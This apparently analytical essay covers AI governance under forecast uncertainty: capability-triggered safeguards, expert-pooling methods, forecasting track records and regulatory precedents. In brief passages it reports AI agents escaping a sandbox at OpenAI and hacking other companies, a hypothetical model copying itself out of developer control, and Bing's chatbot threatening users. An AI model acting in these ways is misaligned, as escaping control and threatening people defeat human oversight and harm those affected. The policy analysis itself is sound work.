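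The harm from acting early is easy to underestimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from April 2026, points out that the harm from premature rules is spread out and hard to measure, while the harm from being unprepared is vivid. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and restrict AI tools that people use for defence. They can also prevent research from starting, and nobody can count how much.

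### Planning for AI in 2025 and 2026

The RAND review is the fullest recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review recommends using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have grave consequences, even if they don't agree on its probability. The review also recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how a policy would change the chances of an outcome.

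The review favours investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. It ties the timing of other policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability first appears, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can begin when job losses occur, but governments must build the programmes in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

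The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* builds its scenarios from six critical uncertainties and updates a set that British policymakers have used widely. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments can't rely on a single forecast of progress to 2030, and proposes controls that depend on conditions and are regularly revised. Girven describes two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants respond to events such as economic disruption and rogue AI agents. Unlike a survey of probabilities, exercises like these can reveal that nobody knows who should make a decision.

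These projects use the ideas of RDM more than its computation. The forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* recommends going further, by generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. This would be harder for AI policy than for the water agency, which could calculate how less rain would affect its costs. There is no comparable model of how a licensing law would affect the long-run outcome of AI. The model used in RDM doesn't have to predict accurately, but it must include whatever might make the policy fail, because thousands of runs can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out.

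### Obligations that depend on what AI can do

Leading AI companies already tie some of their safety measures to their models' capabilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three define levels of dangerous capability and commit to stricter safeguards when a model reaches them. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must halt or withhold deployment.

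A rule of this kind suits a flat distribution of expert opinion because it imposes little burden if dangerous capabilities never appear, and nobody has to agree on how likely they are before it takes effect. But it works only if tests detect the capability and the capability is a good sign of the danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) stresses that adaptive rules need up-to-date information about AI systems, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep detailed records on certain high-risk systems.

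Company triggers also leave gaps. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the situation is. Current policies have no explicit response for this case, and several companies and governments might have to work one out together during the crisis.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared list of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. They wouldn't need to agree on probabilities, and each could see how the others intended to respond.

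That could matter a lot, because uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. Mengesha reports that contributions collapse when nobody knows where the threshold is, even among people who want to cooperate, because they no longer expect others to do their part.

### Triggers that come too late or that nobody obeys

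The RAND review is more sceptical of automatic triggers than Mengesha is. It suggests points at which governments should reconsider their plans, such as when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when it has substantially automated over half of AI research. But it advises against "trip wires" that lead automatically to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single such milestone dramatically changed policy. A threshold's significance is hard to judge in advance, and people argue about it when AI reaches the threshold.

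But this experience can also strengthen the case for committing in advance. If governments tend to explain away milestones as they arrive, a trigger that only starts a discussion may achieve nothing.

Both approaches are harder if AI advances quickly. The review warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and that many of the preparations it recommends might not be ready in time. It proposes starting now with whatever can be done quickly, and tracking several indicators continuously.

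Companies have reasons to avoid binding triggers. Mengesha observes that vague policies preserve their freedom to manoeuvre and their bargaining power, and that Anthropic's approach would allow it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. Such a clause may be reasonable for one company, since holding back alone might not prevent the harm. But if every company had the same clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their safeguards too.

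Tests can also stop measuring what they were meant to measure. The review describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking to get a better score. If a high score brought new obligations, developers would have a reason to aim for a low one. They therefore shouldn't be the only ones running the tests that trigger obligations.

One compromise is to make only temporary measures automatic and leave permanent ones to a later decision. In the two-year example, each false alarm would mean a loss of 4, while a restriction that came just in time would save 70, so the trigger would be worth having even if only one alarm in 17 were real. But political support for it might not last through that many false alarms, because they make a safety rule less credible and, as Mengesha notes, create pressure to relax it.

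## How much weight should a confident minority get?

With an adaptive plan, a regulator can postpone some arguments about probability but still has to decide which futures to prepare for. A few people think most experts have the probabilities badly wrong. A *confident minority* is a small group that puts nearly all its probability on one outcome while most experts spread theirs. A regulator who gives its members the same weight as other experts could waste what they know, but giving them more could let a few overconfident people set policy.

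### What the confident groups believe

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed events since the book came out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, and that he has not added to a retirement account in a decade.

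"Everyone dies" and "better than even" are compatible because "everyone dies" is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Suppose a person gives a 60% chance that a company will build superintelligence within ten years, and a 95% chance that it will then kill everyone. Their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by this route is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. On a survey question that assumes very advanced AI will exist, the same person might answer close to 95%.

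Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes a narrower claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI will cause extinction by 2030 but accepts that it brings many real risks. Neither gives a probability. "Zero concerns" could mean 1% or one in a million, and some pooling methods treat those two answers very differently.

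The leaders of the top AI laboratories are confident about how quickly AI will advance, rather than about how much harm it will do. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the LEAP experts thought too early. The leaders expect both benefits and damage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI may one day help cure all disease, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that whole classes of jobs will go away.

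### What pooling does with ten confident experts

Suppose 90 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and ten others agree on a very different figure. The geometric pool is the geometric mean of all 100 experts' odds.

| The ten say | Mean | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 18.0% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 18.0% | 12.6% | 20% |
| 90% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 20% |

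If 90 of 100 experts say 20%, the median is 20% whatever the other ten say. The mean does depend on the ten, but hardly at all on how certain they are that the risk is low. It is 18.0% whether they say 0.1% or one in a million. Worried experts can also move the mean more than unworried ones, because 20% is closer to 0 than to 100%. The ten can lower the mean from 20% by at most two points but can raise it by up to eight.

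In the geometric pool, people's influence grows without limit as they become more certain. If ten people lower their estimates from 0.1% to one in a million, their odds fall by a factor of about 1,000, and the pooled odds fall by a factor of 1,000 to the power of 0.1, or about 2. The choice between the two pools therefore depends on how much near-certainty should count. The geometric pool makes sense only if the ten can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. The public's answers about extinction changed enormously with how the question was asked, so they give little reason to assume this.

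### Reasons for and against deferring

The odds also show how much a confident minority claims to know. An expert at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and an expert at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which are 36 times higher. To justify the difference, the second expert needs additional evidence that is 36 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Going from 20% down to 0.1% takes evidence that is about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. If everyone has read the same arguments, the minority can't have additional evidence that strong and must be weighing the shared evidence differently.

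Some minorities do have private evidence. People at AI companies work with models the public hasn't seen. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, said in September 2026 that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at those companies think, but calls some of Coxon's claims speculative and others outside Coxon's expertise. Such evidence should help most in forecasting what AI will be able to do next year, and much less in forecasting whether humanity will survive.

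A minority might also understand the problem better because its members have spent years on it, while few of the AI researchers in the largest survey had thought a great deal about it. But most people who study a danger for years already found it convincing when they started, just as people who think AI is harmless are more likely to build it. Members of either group also learn from one another. If the ten experts at 90% all rely on one argument, it might be fairer to count them as one person, which would lower the mean from 27% to 20.8%. The same correction might apply to the other 90 experts, who may all have copied a conventional figure.

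Incentives are another reason for doubt. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. An incentive to give a warning makes it weaker evidence, though it doesn't make it false. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the warning also advertises the product's power. Hearing the warning should raise a 20% credence in the danger only to 22%. If the executive had only a 30% chance of giving the warning without a real danger, hearing it should raise that credence to 43%.

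The argument also applies in the other direction, since LeCun runs an AI company that strict rules could hurt. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which suggests he is sincere because it will be costly if his forecast is wrong, but sincere people can be overconfident.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. *Conciliationists* such as Christensen think both should become much less confident in their answers. Thomas Kelly replies that the friend who calculated correctly has better grounds and needn't lose as much confidence.

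Christensen also considers a friend who announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill. Here it seems reasonable to dismiss the answer rather than meet the friend halfway, because the size of the bill proves it wrong whoever did the arithmetic. People at the two ends of the AI debate often dismiss each other's forecasts in the same way, but nobody has a comparable fact about AI.

Adam Elga holds that people should judge whether someone is a peer without relying on the disputed reasoning. He notes that this is hard when the two sides disagree about many connected questions. They do in the dispute over AI risk, where they disagree about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, whether developers could correct them, and what the incidents of 2026 showed. Setting those questions aside leaves each side little to judge the other by except its record on settled questions.

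### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for turning such records into weights. Experts first give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of several *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much by chance.

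| True values | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. A confident expert therefore gets substantial weight only if they are also well calibrated. Expert B's ranges were too narrow, since half of the true values fell outside them. Even if B scored three times as high as A for narrowness, A would get well over a thousand times B's weight.

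It is easy to find weights that fit questions already answered, so weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported such a test for 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 on the questions used to set the weights. Robert Clemen had earlier checked a smaller set of studies and found no reliable advantage. The evidence now favours Cooke's method for the kind of question that researchers have been able to check.

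AI forecasting has plenty of possible seed questions, such as those about benchmark scores and company revenues, but their answers tend to rise and fall together. In a period of fast progress, an expert who always gives high numbers will look skilled on 20 questions after being right only about the pace of progress. And no seed question resembles "will AI cause human extinction?"

### Surprisingly popular answers

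Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in 2017 that can favour a minority without using anyone's track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will agree with it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think it is, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people answer yes and expect 80% to say the same, while the other 35% answer no but, knowing the mistake is common, expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, that answer is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly picks it. On questions about subjects including general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices,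 the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method works when the minority knows a fact and also knows why others miss it. With AI, it might only measure how well known the minority's view is. Suppose ten of 100 experts think catastrophe is more likely than not. If the panel has barely heard of such people and predicts that 5% of experts hold this view, the pessimists' answer is surprisingly popular. If a television interview leads the panel to predict 20% instead, without teaching anyone anything about AI, the method picks the opposite answer.

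### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other, but months of debate barely narrowed the gap. A conciliationist would have expected it to narrow more if the two groups had seen each other as peers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a rule that assumed no change. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though both groups underestimated how fast it would progress.

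| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four independent results, we could multiply the probabilities, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models explains all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence that favors the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4.

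If a reader starts by trusting the two groups equally, the average extinction forecast is 1.7%. Giving the experts 4 times as much weight would raise it to 2.5%, and 65 times as much would raise it to 3.0%. Even if skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, the record can't raise the average above the experts' own 3%.

Another possible explanation for the experts' advantage is that experts generally expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about the cost of green hydrogen.

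The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. More accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because any correlation would be hard to detect with only 38 questions and similar scores for most participants. But it doesn't support either side's claim to be the better forecasters.

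### Who was right about AI progress?

Later forecasts show a similar pattern to the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Todd, a writer on AI who serves on the LEAP panel, includes his own errors. He forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

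The optimists look worse on a website that grades prominent predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, both by the end of 2025. Both assessments can be right, because the website counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. Five well-known predictions are also too few to give a meaningful success rate.

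*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years, is a useful test of a fast forecast because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and estimated that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, but it was a better guide than a forecast of little change.

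Mathematics produced the clearest result. In 2025, the LEAP panel's median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven problems, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Independent mathematicians checked the proof by computer the day after the announcement, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

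The result modestly favours the confident quarter. An expert at 81% gave a proof within 15 years 2.7 times the probability that an expert at 30% did. If the chance is the same every year, 81% over 15 years is about 10% a year, 60% is about 6%, and 30% is a little over 2%. So even most of the optimists probably thought a proof within about a year was unlikely.

Other forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

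On the speed of progress, company leaders and others who expected rapid advances deserve more weight than a simple headcount would give them, but not all the weight. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and a group that was right during an acceleration may miss a slowdown.

### Does accuracy about abilities carry over to harm?

The best test so far comes from an online survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results. Respondents were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

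| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of weapons risk to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

"Weapons risk" here means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but did worse on risks and real-world effects. Their worry about catastrophe didn't lead them to overestimate every danger, since they thought the higher weapons-risk rating was unlikely. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

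A risk rating describes what a model could help someone do, which is still far from actual harm. If forecasters are less accurate on risk ratings than on benchmarks, a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

Speed does affect forecasts of harm indirectly. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only these two scenarios, raising their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80% raises their probability of catastrophe from 3.6% to 8.4%.

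Someone who agrees with the median expert about what very capable AI would do can't put catastrophe above 10%, however sure they become that progress will be rapid. Anyone who puts it at 90% must therefore disagree with the median expert about what such AI would do, and so must anyone who expects rapid progress and sees almost no danger. Forecasts of benchmark scores don't test either disagreement.

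Waiting is also a weak test. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% a year, someone who forecast 0% every year would still have an 82% chance of being right for ten years in a row. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favor a forecast of zero over one that put extinction by then at slightly more than 50%, but only by a little more than a factor of 2. Incidents short of catastrophe, like those of 2026, could provide better evidence, but only if both sides say beforehand what they expect. Otherwise, one side can attribute an AI's escape to dangerous goals and the other to a flaw in the sandbox.

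### How much extra weight would change a policy?

A regulator only needs to know whether a minority's weight is large enough to change the decision. With the invented payoffs used earlier for three AI policies, no new rules was best if the chance of catastrophe was below 9.4%, a halt was best above 41.5%, and staged licensing was best in between. The 90 experts who put the chance at 20% therefore favour licensing. The table shows how many of them each of the ten minority experts would have to count for before the pooled estimate crossed a threshold.

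| The ten say | Policy they would shift the choice to | Using the mean | Using the geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Halt | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 1% | No new rules | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | No new rules | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The resolved forecasts don't justify counting anyone four times on the question of harm, let alone ten. With the mean, neither minority should change the choice in this example, though the pessimists would need much less extra weight to change it than the optimists would. With the geometric pool, ten experts who write 0.1% could change the choice with less than twice their colleagues' weight, but they lose half of that advantage if they write 1% instead. A regulator who uses that pool should first find out whether the ten meant 0.1% or just "very unlikely".

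## How should regulators use these surveys?

In the Delphi study of 272 AI risk experts, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues argued that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and that it would probably trigger mandatory mitigation. Whether a regulator should accept this argument depends on what the panel's mean represents, what counts as a catastrophe, and where the threshold comes from.

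### From 10% to "intolerable"

The 10% is a mean, so a few high answers could account for much of it. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. For false information, the mean was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so another sample of similar experts might have given a mean below 10%. For the two highest risks, both intervals are entirely above 15%.

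"Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or power cuts across several countries. Experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. After a trial with six experts, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

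Saeri and colleagues cite two frameworks for "intolerable", and both concern dams. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) apply to 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. Under these guidelines, the case for action begins to grow at a lower probability when a failure could kill more people.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline per year | Equivalent over five years | A 10% chance exceeds it by |
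|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 2,000 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 20,000 times |

A 10% chance is far too high by this standard, but so is almost any answer people give in percentages. If 95 members of a panel wrote 0% and five wrote 1%, the mean would be 0.05%, which equals the first guideline. The five-level answer scale could have a larger effect, because the pull towards an even split could by itself produce an answer of 5%, which is 100 times the first guideline.

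Saeri and colleagues could reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on their own panel. They note that forecasting tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe (about 800 million deaths), produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even 0.01% is more than ten times the guideline for dams that could kill 1,000 people or more. This is fair, but it also means the dam guidelines can't separate the risks that need urgent attention from the rest.

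The Bureau of Reclamation introduced interim guidelines in 1997. In the current edition, it defends the 1-in-10,000 figure by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying from any cause in a given year, about 0.9% in 2019. Living below a dam that just meets the guideline raises that risk by roughly a ninetieth.

This reasoning gives opposite answers for AI catastrophes depending on how many people they would kill. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the average person worldwide would have about a 1 in 400,000 risk of dying in it each year, well within the guideline. If it killed everyone, the risk would be about 1 in 50 a year, which exceeds the guideline. The bureau's stricter guidelines for mass casualties would still rule out the first case, but they rest on a separate judgment about large disasters. The bureau also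 says its guidelines are not a broader claim about how much risk society should accept.

Reclamation also relies on expert judgment, but its experts have to show how they reach their estimates. They describe each way a dam could fail as a chain of events. For example, water seeps through fractured rock, the seepage washes soil away and opens a channel, attempts to stop it fail, and the dam gives way. They estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiply these probabilities. A team writes a "dam safety case", which compares the estimate with the dam's design, condition and performance. An estimate above the guideline doesn't justify action by itself. If the bureau has little confidence in the estimate, it first tries to understand the risk better.

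The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) also combines risk estimates with qualitative factors for levees (USACE 2019). The first test in its *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) includes whether society is willing to live with the risk to secure the benefits. The Delphi study included no questions about benefits.

Either agency would treat figures like the panel's as a reason to investigate, but not as enough to decide what to do. AI systems can become much more capable during an investigation, while a dam changes little, and this strengthens the case for interim measures. Reclamation also uses such measures when a permanent repair will take time.

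### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton say they think policymakers should ignore averages of researchers' answers about the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that insurers can use past accidents to estimate the risk of car accidents, and that astronomers can use small impacts and physics to estimate the risk from large asteroids. But they argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have only their own judgment, because there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, for example to developers who would have to stop releasing open models, and an average doesn't provide that explanation.

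They also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust on very small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives an answer below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

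That number depends heavily on the design of the comparison. If both forecasters answer the same questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 800 questions are enough. Researchers could run such a test on rare accidents, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting accidents carries over to AI. The lack of comparable past cases is therefore the more serious objection.

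*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence before governments act. It argues that waiting for such evidence is also a policy choice, and that it favours whoever controls the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

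Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

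They call the cost of registering a model practically negligible. This seems right, but some of their other proposals would be more burdensome. An outside risk assessment, for example, takes time and requires access to valuable secrets. They also respond to the worry that such rules would lead to stricter ones by arguing that, if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers.

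The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate early may adopt ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy. They give no probabilities, but they make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the institute in May 2026, answers an argument for restricting what AI companies can release. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm.

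Many people who worry about extinction still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about drastic measures, which the two expect to make things worse. A reader of their 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase that risk.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI promotes, argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, so they can't wait until such systems exist to start. The argument depends on transformative AI being possible, but it doesn't require a precise probability.

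### How other regulators treat a dissenting expert

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced very different averages. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At many sites, its average depended largely on one of its five ground-motion experts, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others'. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its procedure in 1997.

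SSHAC separated two jobs that surveys usually combine. A *proponent* argues for one model, while an *evaluator* has to weigh all the models fairly, including ones they dislike. Under SSHAC's procedure, one dissenter on a panel of five doesn't automatically get a fifth of the weight, since that view may be much rarer among specialists as a whole. In its 2012 guidance, the NRC went further and asked for the range of "technically defensible interpretations". A model with one supporter can therefore stay in the analysis if it holds up under questioning, and a popular model can be dropped if it doesn't.

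A model with a small weight can still have a large effect on the average. If a model with 5% of the weight gives a 1% annual chance of severe shaking, and the other models give 0.01%, the weighted mean is about 0.06%, and the minority model supplies more than four-fifths of it. In an AI equivalent, an expert who puts catastrophe at 90% would defend a model of how it would happen before other specialists, who would then decide how much weight the model deserved. Full SSHAC studies can take years, so this would suit a few central questions better than 24 different risks.

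The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps *likelihood* separate from *confidence*. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and "likely" means at least 66%. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. The panel's 2010 guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Under a similar rule, a survey couldn't present a 20% given out of ignorance in the same way as a 20% reached after careful thought.

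The IPCC can lower its confidence in a main finding because of a minority view, and it can also report that view separately. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres couldn't be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Averaging the two would have hidden the possibility of a rise near 2 metres, which matters most to someone building a sea wall.

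The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) 2014 guidance on expert elicitation describes three procedures that treat dissenters differently. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss the evidence and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them, so a dissenter with good reasons can widen that distribution. In Cooke's method, experts are scored on seed questions, whose answers are already known to the assessors, and a dissenter who does badly on them may get no weight. In the Delphi method, the dissenter's answer remains one among many, but the dissenter can send written reasons to the other experts. EFSA's later guidance on uncertainty also lets assessors report a result as "inconclusive" if they can't narrow the probability from 0–100%, and EFSA's scientific panels record minority opinions.

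### What AI rules require as evidence

Survey results have no direct legal effect under the main AI rules of late 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists expert panels and surveys among the background information that companies can gather, but it also calls for tests of the model itself and an estimate of how likely and severe the harm could be.

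California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe has far higher thresholds for deaths and financial losses. New York has passed a similar law to California's, but there is no comprehensive federal equivalent. Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute relies largely on developers' cooperation to test their models.

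These rules mainly require documents, tests and incident reports, most of which developers produce themselves. They don't require a government to show that catastrophe is probable before a duty applies, or a developer to prove that a model is safe.

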